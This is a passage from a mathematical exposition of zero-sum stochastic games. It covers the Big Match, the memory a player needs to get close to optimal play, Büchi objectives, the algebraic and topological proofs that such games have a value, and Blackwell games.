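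The runner still has no optimal strategy. If the runner never runs, a thrower who never throws gets 0. Otherwise, the thrower can wait for the first round in which the runner runs with positive probability $p$, throw then, and get $-0.5\,(1-p)$, which is more than −0.5.

But the thrower has no hyperoptimal strategy either. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the thrower throws in round $n$ if they still have the snowball. If $p_n > 1/2$ in every round, the runner hides until the thrower throws, and the thrower gets −0.5. If $p_n \le 1/2$ in some round $n$, the runner hides until round $n$ and runs in that round. The thrower then gets −0.5 if the snowball has already been thrown and $-(1-p_n) \le -0.5$ if it has not.

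Asadi and colleagues give a test that separates the two games. It applies to terminal-reward games with a single non-absorbing state and a negative value $v$. Suppose the maximiser repeats a mixed action $x$ and the opponent repeats an action $b$. Let $\text{abs}(x,b)$ be the probability that the game ends in a given round, and $\text{imm}(x,b)$ the expected reward from its ending in that round. If the game can end at all, the expected payoff is $\text{imm}/\text{abs}$, so $x$ is optimal exactly when

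$$c_b(x)=\text{imm}(x,b)-v\cdot\text{abs}(x,b)\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every }b.$$

An action $b$ is critical if $c_b(x)=0$ for every optimal $x$. The maximiser has a hyperoptimal strategy exactly when some optimal memoryless strategy is stalling, meaning that the game is certain to continue against every critical action. The test gives the following results for a thrower who throws with probability $q$.

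| | Ordinary snowball, $v=-1$ | Explosive snowball, $v=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c_b$ if the runner runs | $q$ | $q-0.5$ |
| $c_b$ if the runner hides | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal values of $q$ | All | 0.5 and above |
| Critical action | Hiding | Hiding |
| Is never throwing ($q=0$), the only way to stall, optimal? | Yes | No |

The maximiser secretly flips a coin to choose between the stalling strategy and an optimal memoryless strategy that uses as many actions as possible. The opponent can hold the memoryless strategy to the value $v$ only by sticking to critical actions. But if the coin chose the stalling strategy, the game then never ends and the maximiser gets 0, which is more than $v$.

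### The Big Match

In all these games the runner has a memoryless strategy that is nearly optimal. The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, is different because rewards arrive during play. Every day the minimiser writes down 0 or 1, and the maximiser predicts which without seeing it. A correct prediction scores one point. The first time the maximiser predicts 1, that day's score repeats forever.

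| | Minimiser writes 0 | Minimiser writes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser predicts 0 | 1 today, play goes on | 0 today, play goes on |
| Maximiser predicts 1 | 0 forever | 1 forever |

The payoff is the long-run average score. A minimiser who tosses a fair coin every day holds the maximiser to exactly 1/2, whatever the maximiser does.

Suppose the maximiser predicts 1 with the same probability $p$ every day. If $p$ is positive, the minimiser always writes 0, and the game eventually freezes at 0. If $p$ is 0, the minimiser always writes 1, and every prediction is wrong. Therefore no memoryless strategy guarantees the maximiser more than 0.

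Probabilities that depend on the day, but not on what the minimiser has written, do not help the maximiser. The chance that the game freezes on each day is then fixed in advance. These chances add up to at most 1, so for any ε > 0 there is a day $n$ after which the remaining chances add up to less than ε. The minimiser writes 0 up to day $n$ and 1 from then on. If the game freezes by day $n$, the payoff is 0. If it never freezes, the maximiser keeps predicting 0 while the minimiser writes 1, so the payoff is again 0. Only a freeze after day $n$ gives a positive payoff, so the maximiser's expected payoff is less than ε.

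The date does help if the maximiser also knows when the game will end. *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2023) explains that a maximiser who predicts 1 with probability $1/(k+1)$ when $k$ days remain secures an average of 1/2. In the discounted game, Shapley's equation gives the probability of predicting 1 as $(1-\lambda)/(2-\lambda)$ every day, for example 1/101 when $\lambda=0.99$. These probabilities tend to 0 as $k$ grows or $\lambda$ approaches 1, and the limiting strategy, "always predict 0", guarantees the maximiser nothing.

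The maximiser can do better than a memoryless strategy by reacting to what the minimiser has written, which takes away the minimiser's safe plans. A long run of 0s followed by 1s forever, for instance, works only if the maximiser ignores the minimiser's past choices. If the game has not frozen by day 1,000, the maximiser faces exactly the same game as on day 1, and past scores have no effect on a long-run average. Hansen and colleagues warn that treating the past as a sunk cost for these reasons leads to the wrong conclusion.

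### Blackwell and Ferguson's count

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved the Big Match in 1968. Their maximiser keeps a running count $k$, the number of 0s minus the number of 1s that the minimiser has written so far. For a fixed whole number $N$, the maximiser predicts 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{(k+N+1)^2}.$$

If the minimiser mostly writes 0, the maximiser scores by predicting 0, the count rises, and there is little reason to gamble. If the minimiser mostly writes 1, the maximiser scores less often, the count falls, and the gamble becomes more likely. With $N=9$, the maximiser gambles with probability 1/100 on the first day, 1/25 when there have been five more 1s than 0s, and 1 when there have been nine more.

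To see what this guarantees, write $m=k+N$ and give each position a worth. A game frozen at 1 is worth 1 and a game frozen at 0 is worth 0. A game still in progress is worth

$$f(m)=\frac{m}{2(m+1)},$$

which is always below 1/2. Let $m$ be at least 1. If the minimiser writes 0 today, the game either freezes at 0 or goes on with $m+1$, so the expected worth tomorrow is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{(m+1)^2}\Big)f(m+1)=\frac{m(m+2)}{(m+1)^2}\cdot\frac{m+1}{2(m+2)}=f(m).$$

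If the minimiser writes 1, the game either freezes at 1 or goes on with $m-1$, and the expected worth is

$$\frac{1}{(m+1)^2}+\frac{m(m+2)}{(m+1)^2}\cdot\frac{m-1}{2m}=\frac{m^2+m}{2(m+1)^2}=f(m).$$

So on average the worth stays the same whatever the minimiser writes. At $m=0$ the maximiser predicts 1 for certain, and the worth goes from 0 to either 0 or 1. The expected worth therefore never falls below its initial value $f(N)$. Since a game in progress is worth less than 1/2, after any number of days

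$$\Pr(\text{frozen at }1)+\tfrac12\Pr(\text{not frozen})\;\ge\;\frac{N}{2(N+1)}.$$

It remains to check that a game that never freezes pays at least 1/2. The maximiser predicts 1 as soon as the minimiser has written $N$ more 1s than 0s, so in such a game the number of 1s is never more than $N$ ahead. At least about half of the maximiser's predictions of 0 are therefore correct, and the long-run average is at least 1/2. The strategy thus guarantees $N/(2(N+1))$.

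By the same calculation, the expected average over the first $T$ days is at least $N/(2(N+1))-(N+1)/(2T)$. With $N=99$, the maximiser guarantees an expected average of 0.495 in the long run and at least 0.49 over the first $T$ days for every $T \ge 10{,}000$. A larger $N$ brings the long-run guarantee closer to 1/2, but more days are needed to get near that guarantee.

The value is therefore 1/2, but no strategy guarantees exactly 1/2. A maximiser who never predicts 1 gets 0 against a minimiser who always writes 1. Otherwise, take a shortest sequence of 0s and 1s after which the maximiser predicts 1 with some probability $p>0$. The minimiser writes that sequence, then a 0, and then chooses each day's number by tossing a fair coin, which gives the maximiser $(1-p)/2$.

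The count could also be part of the state, which makes the state space infinite. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) cites a 1995 theorem by Fristedt and colleagues that every state with a count then has value 1/2. In a related reachability game whose counts are never negative, the maximiser has no single memoryless strategy that is ε-optimal from every state, but one bit of memory that the opponent can see is enough.

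### How little memory is enough

The running count can take about $2T$ different values in $T$ days. Elon Kohlberg extended the approach to all mean-payoff games with one non-absorbing state, and Mertens and Neyman extended it to all finite mean-payoff games, again with a memory that grows in proportion to the length of play. Would a fixed, finite memory be enough?

Suppose the maximiser has a finite memory, possibly updated at random, and does not use the date, while the minimiser can see the current memory state. The minimiser then writes 0 whenever the memory state gives the prediction 1 a positive probability, and 1 otherwise. The game never freezes at 1. Each time the minimiser writes 0, the game freezes at 0 with at least a fixed probability, because a finite memory has a smallest positive probability of predicting 1. So the minimiser writes 0 only finitely often, and the long-run average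 is 0. The argument does not apply to the running count, because the count is unbounded and the probability of predicting 1 can be arbitrarily small.

A maximiser who knows the date can also let these probabilities shrink, so the argument no longer applies. Whether a clock and a finite memory could be enough was long an open problem, until Hansen and colleagues showed in the 2023 paper that a clock and one bit suffice. Their maximiser divides time into longer and longer epochs, each a negligible part of the time so far, and in each epoch tests whether the minimiser is writing clearly more 1s than 0s. The test must make the game almost as likely to freeze at 1 as at 0, and it must keep epochs full of 1s to a small share of the time before a freeze.

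The maximiser has to keep the bit secret. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, prove that if the maximiser's memory is finite and the minimiser can see it, the maximiser cannot guarantee more than 0 in the long run, even with a clock. The updates must also be random, because a minimiser who knows the strategy can work out the result of a deterministic update.

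| What the maximiser can use besides the current state | Can it get close to 1/2? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| The date | No |
| Finite memory | No |
| The date and a finite memory that the minimiser can see | No |
| The date and one secret, randomly updated bit | Yes |
| The count of 0s minus 1s | Yes |
| A randomly updated memory that the minimiser can see, with a number of states that grows like $\log T$ | Yes |

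The last row, also from the 2025 paper, covers every finite mean-payoff game. In each, both players have ε-optimal strategies that do not depend on the date and, with probability close to 1, use at most on the order of $\log T$ memory states in the first $T$ stages, for all $T$. Without random updates or a clock, the number of states in the Big Match has to grow in proportion to $T$, so Blackwell and Ferguson's count is about as small as possible for that kind of memory. Earlier, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký (2016), in *The Big Match in Small Space*, found strategies that need only on the order of $\log\log T$ bits for the Big Match and other games with one non-absorbing state, but these strategies require the memory to be secret.

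### A value of 1 and a guarantee of 0

The gap can be wider than in the Big Match. Vrieze gives an example by Thuijsman with two non-absorbing states.

| State 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, stay in state 1 | 0, go to state 2 |
| Bottom | 1 forever | 0 forever |

| State 2 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, stay in state 2 | 2, stay in state 2 |
| Bottom | 1 forever | 0, go to state 1 |

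Both states have value 1, but no memoryless strategy of the maximiser, who picks the row, guarantees more than 0. If the maximiser never plays Bottom in one of the states, the minimiser chooses Right in the other state to move play there, and then plays Left forever. If the maximiser plays Bottom with positive probability in both states, the minimiser always plays Right. Play then keeps returning to state 1, and each visit has the same positive probability of leading to payoff 0 forever, so this eventually happens.

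Vrieze also identifies cases where memoryless strategies suffice. In every finite mean-payoff game, the maximiser has a memoryless strategy that guarantees the value from at least one of the states with the highest value. In Thuijsman's game, this is the absorbing state that pays 1 forever. If all states have the same value, the optimal memoryless strategies of the discounted game are ε-optimal for both players under the mean payoff, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. Games like the Big Match can therefore arise only when a mistake may lead to a state with a different value.

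### Infinitely many trips

A small change to the snowball game produces the same gap without rewards along the way. After every safe trip home, the runner goes back behind the rock and the thrower gets a new snowball. A hit ends the game. The runner wants to get home infinitely often, a Büchi objective. *Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2022) uses an abstract version of this game.

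A runner who runs with a fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$ in each round loses to a thrower who always throws, because each throw hits with probability $\varepsilon$, so a hit eventually comes with probability 1. A runner who never runs makes no trips against a thrower who never throws. So no memoryless strategy guarantees the runner more than 0.

With infinite memory, the runner can win with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ by running with probability $\varepsilon/2^k$ in each round of the $k$-th trip. As in the single-trip game, the risk of a hit during that trip is at most $\varepsilon/2^k$, so the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$. The runner has to count trips rather than rounds, because if the probability halved after every round, the runner would probably never leave while the thrower kept waiting.

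Finite memory is not enough, by much the same argument as in the Big Match. A thrower who can track the runner's memory state throws exactly when the runner would run with positive probability in that state. Each throw hits the runner with at least some fixed probability, and in all other rounds the runner stays behind the rock. Luca de Alfaro and Rupak Majumdar had already shown that a Büchi player may need infinite memory even to get close to the value.

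A co-Büchi player, who wants to visit the target set only finitely often, always has ε-optimal memoryless strategies. Roughly, this is because a Büchi player has to take the same small risk infinitely many times, while a co-Büchi player can stop. For example, in the original snowball game, let the target set consist of the rock and the wet state, so that the runner wins by getting home and staying there. The runner needs to make only one trip, and can make its risk as small as desired by running with a small enough fixed probability.

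For exactly optimal strategies, the roles are reversed. Bordais and colleagues prove that if a Büchi player has an optimal strategy from every state, some memoryless strategy is optimal from every state. A co-Büchi player may need infinite memory to play optimally, even though memoryless strategies come arbitrarily close to optimal. The table lists the memory a maximiser may need in a finite concurrent game.

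| Objective | To come within ε of the value | To play optimally, if an optimal strategy exists |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No memory | No memory (an optimal strategy always exists) |
| Reachability | No memory | No memory |
| Büchi | Infinite memory | No memory, if optimal strategies exist from every state |
| Co-Büchi | No memory | Infinite memory |
| Parity with three or more priorities | Infinite memory | Infinite memory |

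In turn-based games, pure memoryless strategies are optimal in every row, so the differences come entirely from simultaneous choices. Bordais and colleagues trace these differences to the tables of outcomes at individual states, as they did for determined game forms. For the properties that can fail, such as having ε-optimal memoryless strategies in Büchi games, they identify the safe tables. Any game built only from safe tables has the property, and every unsafe table is the only non-trivial table in some game that lacks it.

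### Partners without a shared coin

In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) study reachability games in which several partners, rather than a single maximiser, play against one opponent. The partners agree on their strategies beforehand, but each must randomise independently.

In one example, two robots want to move an object through a sliding door, and at every step the opponent opens either the left or the right side. The robots win if both push towards the open side, try again if both push towards the closed side, and break the object if they push in different directions. With a shared secret coin, they always push the same way and win with probability 1. Without one, each robot does best to toss its own fair coin. At every step they win with probability 1/4, break the object with probability 1/2, and try again with probability 1/4, so they win with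 probability 1/3 overall.

But if the opponent commits first, the robots can agree on a side that the opponent opens with positive probability, keep pushing that way, and win with probability 1. The sup inf is 1/3 and the inf sup is 1, so the game has no value. This does not contradict Everett's theorem, which is about a single maximiser who can choose any probability distribution over the available actions.

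If the partners can guarantee a probability strictly above some threshold $t$, they can still do so with memoryless strategies. Brice and colleagues prove this using the iterates $u_n$ of the previous section, with each partner randomising separately. They choose $n$ such that $u_n$ exceeds $t$ at the starting state, and define the rank of a state as the first $k$ at which $u_k$ equals $u_n$ at that state. In a state of rank $k$, the partners play the choice that was best when $k$ moves were left.

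The expected value of $u_n$ at the current state then never falls. While play moves among states with the same positive value of $u_n$, the rank drops at every move. The rank cannot drop forever, so play cannot stay among these states forever. It eventually reaches either the target or a state where $u_n$ is 0, and it reaches the target with probability at least $u_n>t$. This argument does not require the game to have a value. By a separate argument, partners who can win with probability 1 can also do it without memory.

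Surprisingly, the result fails if the opponent must use a memoryless strategy. In another of their games, the opponent and two partners each choose $a$ or $b$, and the partners win if all three choices match and lose otherwise. The first partner can instead wait, and then everyone sees what the opponent chose and the game starts again.

Memoryless partners can guarantee a winning probability of only 1/4, by tossing separate fair coins. Partners with memory wait once and then both copy the opponent's last choice. If the opponent chooses $a$ with probability $q$, this wins with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is at least 1/2. Waiting longer does not improve the guarantee, because the opponent may be tossing a fair coin. The opponent's past choice helps the partners because it gives them a common signal, and a memoryless opponent cannot react to their having seen it.

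A maximiser can also need memory against a memoryless minimiser. In the Big Match, the minimiser's replies to a memoryless maximiser were already memoryless, so a memoryless maximiser still guarantees only 0 when the minimiser is restricted to memoryless strategies. But a maximiser who knows the date can now guarantee exactly 1/2, by predicting 1 with probability 1/2 on the first day and predicting 0 on every later day. If the minimiser writes 0 with probability $q$ each day, the expected payoff is $\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12q=\tfrac12$. Knowing the date is not enough in every game. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) gives the minimiser one more action in the Big Match, and in that game no strategy based only on the state and the date is close to optimal for all sufficiently patient players.

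## Algebraic and topological proofs: a value without memoryless strategies

The Big Match has a value, but the maximiser can get close to it only by reacting to past play. Blackwell and Ferguson designed their counting strategy for that game alone. Two later proofs cover every finite game with a mean payoff, by very different methods. The algebraic proof follows the discounted games as the players become more patient, and constructs a strategy that needs only one number as memory. The topological proof covers nearly every payoff studied so far, but gives very little information about the strategies.

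### Discounted values as roots of polynomials

Let $\rho=1-\lambda$ be the weight of the present stage, often called the discount rate, and let $v_\rho(s)$ be the value of state $s$ in the discounted game. Patient players have $\rho$ close to 0.

Suppose someone proposes a number $w(s)$ and mixed actions $x_s$ and $y_s$ for every state. Write $m_s(a,b)=\rho\,r(s,a,b)+(1-\rho)\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,b)(s')\,w(s')$ for the entries of the local matrix game. The proposal consists of the discounted values and optimal mixed actions exactly when

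$$\sum_a x_s(a)\,m_s(a,b)\ge w(s)\ \text{ for every }b,\qquad \sum_b y_s(b)\,m_s(a,b)\le w(s)\ \text{ for every }a,$$

because these inequalities make $w$ the fixed point of the Shapley operator. They involve only addition, multiplication and comparison. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg took advantage of this in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games*.

By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison, "there exists" and "for all" has an equivalent without the last two. Apply this to the statement that there exist mixed actions, and values for the other states, that satisfy the inequalities together with $\rho$ and $v$. What remains is a list of polynomial equations and inequalities in $\rho$ and $v$ alone. For each $\rho$, only one $v$ satisfies them. If they were all strict inequalities, a slightly different $v$ would satisfy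 them too, so $v$ must be the root of a polynomial whose coefficients depend on $\rho$. In the snowball game, with the hider as maximiser, the equation is

$$(1-\rho)\,v^2-2v+1=0,$$

and the only root between 0 and 1 is $v=1/(1+\sqrt\rho)$.

Near $\rho=0$, such a root has an expansion in fractional powers of $\rho$, known as a Puiseux series:

$$v_\rho(s)=c_0+c_1\rho^{1/M}+c_2\rho^{2/M}+\cdots$$

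for some whole number $M$. For the snowball game $M=2$, and the series is $1-\sqrt\rho+\rho-\rho^{3/2}+\cdots$. Negative powers cannot occur because the values are bounded. So $v_\rho(s)$ has a limit as $\rho$ tends to 0, namely $c_0$. Bewley and Kohlberg found a similar expansion for the optimal strategies. Unlike in turn-based games, the optimal probabilities may keep moving as $\rho$ tends to 0, as the hider's do, but they too move along an algebraic curve.

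Later proofs that the limit exists do not use Tarski's theorem. Attia and Oliu-Barton report that Szczechla, Connell, Filar and Vrieze used complex analytic geometry in the late 1990s, and that Oliu-Barton later needed only finite Markov chains and a theorem on linear systems.

### From discounted games to long ones

The expansion also implies that $v_\rho$ has bounded variation near $\rho = 0$. For small $\rho$ its derivative is at most a constant times $\rho^{1/M-1}$, which may be infinite at 0 but has a finite integral. Renault uses the bounded variation to show that the values of the $n$-stage games converge to the same limit, with an argument he believes is Abraham Neyman's.

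Let $V_n$ be the vector of values of the $n$-stage game, as averages per stage, and let $w_n$ be the vector of discounted values for $\rho=1/n$. If $T$ is the Shapley operator without discounting, then

$$(n+1)\,V_{n+1}=T(nV_n),\qquad (n+1)\,w_{n+1}=T(nw_{n+1}).$$

Since $T$ never increases distances, $(n+1)\|w_{n+1}-V_{n+1}\|$ is at most $n\|w_{n+1}-V_n\|$, and so at most $n\|w_{n+1}-w_n\|+n\|w_n-V_n\|$. Adding up these inequalities gives

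$$\|w_m-V_m\|\;\le\;\frac1m\sum_{n=1}^{m-1}n\,\|w_{n+1}-w_n\|.$$

The steps $\|w_{n+1}-w_n\|$ have a finite sum, so the right-hand side tends to 0. In the snowball game with four stages, $V_4=136/209$, about 0.651, and $w_4=2/3$.

The $n$-stage values need not have a series expansion in fractional powers of $n$. Bewley and Kohlberg gave an example in which $V_n$ behaves like $(\ln n)/n$ for large $n$, which no such series can do.

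### Playing without knowing the length

A player who knows how many stages the game lasts can use the optimal strategy for that length, but a player who knows only that the game is long has a harder problem, as in the Big Match.

A number $v$ is the uniform value of a game if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, the maximiser has one strategy that secures an average payoff of at least $v-\varepsilon$ in every game with more than $N$ stages, and the minimiser has one that keeps the average to at most $v+\varepsilon$. Here $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$ but not on the opponent's strategy. In *Stochastic games have a value* (1982), Mertens and Neyman announced that every finite game has a uniform value, equal to the limit of the discounted values. The same strategies guarantee $v$ to within $\varepsilon$ in the infinite game, whether the payoff is the lower or the upper limit of the averages. Monash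 had independently announced a weaker result, in which $N$ could depend on the opponent's strategy.

Their maximiser always plays as if the game were discounted, but keeps changing the discount rate. In the original proof, the maximiser keeps the rate fixed for a block of stages, then resets it according to the payoffs in that block. Renault presents a version that resets it after every stage.

Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The maximiser keeps a score $d_t$, and a fixed decreasing function $D$ converts rates into scores, so that $d_t=D(\rho_t)$. A high score means a low rate and so a patient player. At stage $t$, the maximiser plays an optimal mixed action of the $\rho_t$-discounted game in the current state $s_t$. After seeing the reward $r_t$ and the next state, the maximiser updates the score:

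$$d_{t+1}=\max\{d_1,\ d_t+r_t-v_{\rho_t}(s_{t+1})+4\varepsilon\}.$$

If the reward exceeds the value of the new state, the score rises and the maximiser can be patient. If rewards are poor, the score falls and the maximiser gives more weight to the present. The score never falls below its starting value $d_1$.

### Why the guarantee is uniform

The proof tracks the worth of the current position, $v_{\rho_t}(s_t)$. Since the maximiser's action is optimal in the discounted game,

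$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_{\rho_t}(s_{t+1})\big]-v_{\rho_t}(s_t)\;\ge\;-\rho_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_t-v_{\rho_t}(s_{t+1})\big],$$

where the expectations are conditional on the history so far. On average, then, the position can lose worth only if the rewards are above it, and the loss is at most $\rho_t$ times the surplus.

The score records this surplus. Let $\varphi$ be the function with $\varphi(0)=0$ that falls by about $\rho c$ whenever the score rises by a small amount $c$, and let

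$$Z_t=v_{\rho_t}(s_t)-\varphi(\rho_t).$$

The score rises by at least the surplus plus $4\varepsilon$, so the fall in $\varphi$ makes up for the loss of worth and leaves $4\varepsilon\rho_t$ over. Two errors reduce this gain. The formula for the change in $\varphi$ is only approximate, and the switch from $\rho_t$ to $\rho_{t+1}$ changes the values $v_\rho$ slightly. By choosing $D$ suitably, Renault keeps each error below $\varepsilon\rho_t$. This is where bounded variation comes in, because without it no suitable $D$ need exist. What is left is

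$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{t+1}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[Z_t]+2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_t].$$

If the starting rate $\rho_1$ is small enough, $\varphi(\rho_1)$ is below $\varepsilon$. Since $Z_t$ never decreases on average, the expected worth of the position at every stage is at least $v_{\rho_1}(s_1)-\varepsilon$. And since $Z_t$ is never above 1, the rates have a finite expected sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\rho_t\Big]\;\le\;\frac1\varepsilon.$$

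So the expected number of stages at which the score is at its floor, where the rate is $\rho_1$, is at most $1/(\varepsilon\rho_1)$, whatever the opponent does and however long the game lasts.

Now turn the updating rule round. Except when the score hits the floor, the reward $r_t$ equals the worth of the next position plus the rise in the score minus $4\varepsilon$. At the floor, the equation may be off by at most 1. When we add up the rewards over $T$ stages, the rises in the score add up to $d_{T+1}-d_1$, which is never negative. The expected average reward is therefore at least

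$$v-7\varepsilon-\frac{1}{\varepsilon\rho_1T},$$

which exceeds $v-8\varepsilon$ for all large $T$, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who holds the rewards down for a long time has to let the position improve at a rate of about $\rho_1$ times the shortfall, and the position cannot be worth more than 1.

In the Big Match $v_\rho=1/2$ for every $\rho$, which simplifies the construction. Since $D(\rho)=1/\sqrt\rho$, we have $\rho=1/d^2$, and the discounted-optimal chance of predicting 1 is $\rho/(1+\rho)=1/(d^2+1)$. As long as the maximiser predicts 0, each correct prediction adds 1/2 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 1/2, and the score also rises by $4\varepsilon$ every day. Apart from this drift, the score is half of Blackwell and Ferguson's count, and the formula for the chance of predicting 1 is nearly the same as theirs.

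Renault's proof is more general than Blackwell and Ferguson's, but its guarantee takes much longer to apply. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, Renault's conditions require a starting score of about 7,200 in the Big Match, which makes the chance of predicting 1 on the first day about one in 52 million. The proof then guarantees an average within 0.08 of 1/2 only after hundreds of billions of days, whereas Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy with $N=9$ guarantees this after 167 days.

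### What the player remembers

Besides the current state, the maximiser remembers only the score, not the stage number or the list of past moves. But the number of values the score can take grows in proportion to the number of stages played.

Hansen and colleagues need only logarithmic memory because they restrict the score to the values $M,\gamma M,\gamma^2M,\dots$, with $\gamma$ slightly above 1, and update it at random. Suppose $\gamma=1.01$ and the score is 1,000,000. Instead of adding a surplus of 1, the maximiser adds 10,000 with probability 1/10,000. The expected change is the same, and there are only about 700 possible scores between a thousand and a million. This resembles approximate counting, a technique for keeping a large tally in very few bits, except that the score can also go down. It is still open whether a finite secret memory is enough in every finite mean-payoff game,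 as it is in the Big Match with a clock.

The maximiser also has to see the rewards. Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that in discounted games, by contrast, players don't need to see past actions. In the Big Match, a maximiser who cannot see the rewards knows only the current stage number, and so cannot guarantee more than 0. The minimiser still cannot hold the payoff below 1/2 against a maximiser who knows the minimiser's strategy.

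*Constant Payoff Property in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with a Finite Horizon* (2024) notes another consequence of having a single strategy that is good for all long games. If both players use such strategies, the average reward is close to the value both after a tenth of a very long game and after half of it, so neither player can save up gains for the end.

### Infinitely many actions

Tarski's theorem applies because the game has finitely many states and actions. Renault describes a variant of a game by Bruno Ziliotto in which discounted values do not converge, although there are only four states and both players always know everything.

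Two of the states are absorbing and pay 0 and 1 forever. In the state Poor, which pays 0, the maximiser chooses $\alpha$ from 0, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. Play moves to Rich with probability $\alpha$ and gets stuck at 0 forever with probability $\alpha^2$. In Rich, which pays 1, the minimiser chooses any $\beta$ between 0 and 1/2. Play moves to Poor with probability $\beta$ and gets stuck at 1 forever with probability $\beta^2$. Each player wants to leave quickly, but a larger $\alpha$ or $\beta$ also raises the risk of getting stuck at the reward that is worse for that player.

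For small $\rho$, Renault's equations give a value close to $2a/(1+a)^2$ from either state, where $a=\alpha/\sqrt\rho$ for the best available $\alpha$. The ideal choice, $a=1$, is available when $\rho$ is a positive integer power of 1/16, and the value is then close to 1/2. At four times such a $\rho$, the nearest choices are $a=1/2$ and $a=2$, and both give 4/9. The discounted values therefore keep oscillating between about 4/9 and 1/2 as $\rho$ tends to 0.

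Mertens and Neyman's argument extends to games with finitely many states and compact sets of actions, provided the discounted values have bounded variation. *Uniform Value for Recursive Games with Compact Actions* (2016) uses this to show that terminal-reward games of this kind have a uniform value and that both players have ε-optimal memoryless strategies.

### Borel payoffs

The topological proof starts from the payoff instead of the discounted games. Some sets of plays are determined by finitely many stages, such as the set of plays that are in a certain state at stage 5. The Borel sets are those that can be built from these by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. For example, the set of plays that visit the target infinitely often is Borel. For each $n$, the plays that visit the target at some stage after $n$ form a countable union of sets of the first kind, and a play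 visits the target infinitely often if it belongs to all of these unions. A payoff is Borel if, for every number $c$, the plays worth more than $c$ form a Borel set.

All seven payoffs in this theory are Borel. So are less natural ones, such as Gimbert's example of a payoff that is 1 if the play eventually repeats in a cycle and 0 otherwise. Constructing a payoff that is not Borel takes some effort.

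In 1969 David Blackwell introduced games in which two players move simultaneously, see each other's moves, and go on forever, with a payoff that depends on the entire sequence of moves. He proved that these games have a value if each player has finitely many moves to choose from and the winning set is a countable intersection of open sets. A winning set is open if every win is certain after finitely many moves. The set of plays that visit a target infinitely often is an example of such an intersection. *Blackwell Games* (Vervoort, 1996) extended the result to countable unions of these intersections, which include every parity objective. *The determinacy of Blackwell games* (Martin, 1998) then proved it for all bounded Borel payoffs.

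### Turning simultaneous moves into alternating ones

Donald Martin proved in 1975 that in every game with alternating moves, no chance and a Borel winning set, one of the players has a pure winning strategy. His 1998 paper reduces Blackwell's games to such games. Gimbert's slides give the rules of the reduction.

Let the payoff $f$ lie between 0 and 1, and choose a number $v$. In the auxiliary game $G_v$, the players maintain a number $w_n$, which starts at $w_0=v$. In each round:

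- The maximiser writes down a number $h(a,b)$ between 0 and 1 for every pair of actions, such that the matrix game with these entries has value at least $w_n$.
- The minimiser picks any pair $(a,b)$ with $h(a,b)>0$, and $w_{n+1}=h(a,b)$.

The maximiser wins if the upper limit of the numbers $w_n$ is at most the value of $f$ on the resulting play. The entry $h(a,b)$ is in effect a claim about what the maximiser can still secure after $a$ and $b$, and the minimiser looks for a sequence of moves on which these claims turn out too high. The players no longer move simultaneously, so by the 1975 theorem one of them has a winning strategy.

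Suppose the maximiser has the winning strategy. In the original game, the maximiser uses it to compute the matrix $h$ at every stage and plays an optimal mixed action in $h$. The expected value of $w_n$ never falls, and since the $w_n$ are bounded, they converge with probability 1. Their limit is at most $f$, so the expected payoff is at least $v$.

Suppose the minimiser wins $G_v$. After a given history, let $u(a,b)$ be the infimum of the promises $h(a,b)$ to which the minimiser's winning strategy responds with the pair $(a,b)$, or 1 if it never does. The matrix game with payoffs $u$ has value at most $w_n$. If its value were larger than $w_n+c$ for some $c>0$, the maximiser could lower every entry by $c$, stopping at 0, and offer the resulting promises. The minimiser's strategy would then have to respond with some pair $(a,b)$ whose promise is below $u(a,b)$, which contradicts the definition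 of $u$.

So in the original game the minimiser plays an optimal mixed action in $u$. After the players have chosen $a$ and $b$, the minimiser imagines that the maximiser had made a promise at most $\varepsilon/2^{n+1}$ above $u(a,b)$ that leads to this pair. The expected value of $w_n$ then never rises above $v+\varepsilon$. Since the imagined run follows a winning strategy, $f$ is below the upper limit of the $w_n$, and the expected payoff is at most $v+\varepsilon$. (If the actual pair is one that the strategy never picks, $u$ is 1 there, and no payoff is larger than that.)

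A maximiser who wins $G_v$ also wins $G_u$ for every $u < v$. The value of the original game is therefore the number $v$ at which the winner of $G_v$ changes.

### Chance and infinitely many states

The reduction also handles chance moves. The maximiser makes a promise $h(a,b,s')$ for each possible next state $s'$ as well, and averages over $s'$ to obtain the matrix. In *Stochastic Games with Borel Payoffs*, Maitra and Sudderth state the resulting theorem that every stochastic game with countably many states, finitely many actions and a bounded Borel payoff has a value. They had already found the value for payoffs defined by an upper limit in *Borel Stochastic Games with Lim Sup Payoff* (1993), by iterating an operator transfinitely.

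Under the usual rules of probability, the sets of actions have to be finite. If two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, whoever commits first almost certainly loses, even with a random choice, so this one-stage game has no value. The abstract of *Finitely additive stochastic games with Borel measurable payoffs* (1998) covers arbitrary sets of states and actions by requiring probabilities to add up only over finitely many events.

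*Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) points out that Blackwell's games are stochastic games with countably many states if we count each history as a state. Every strategy is then memoryless, but only because the state contains everything a player might need to remember.

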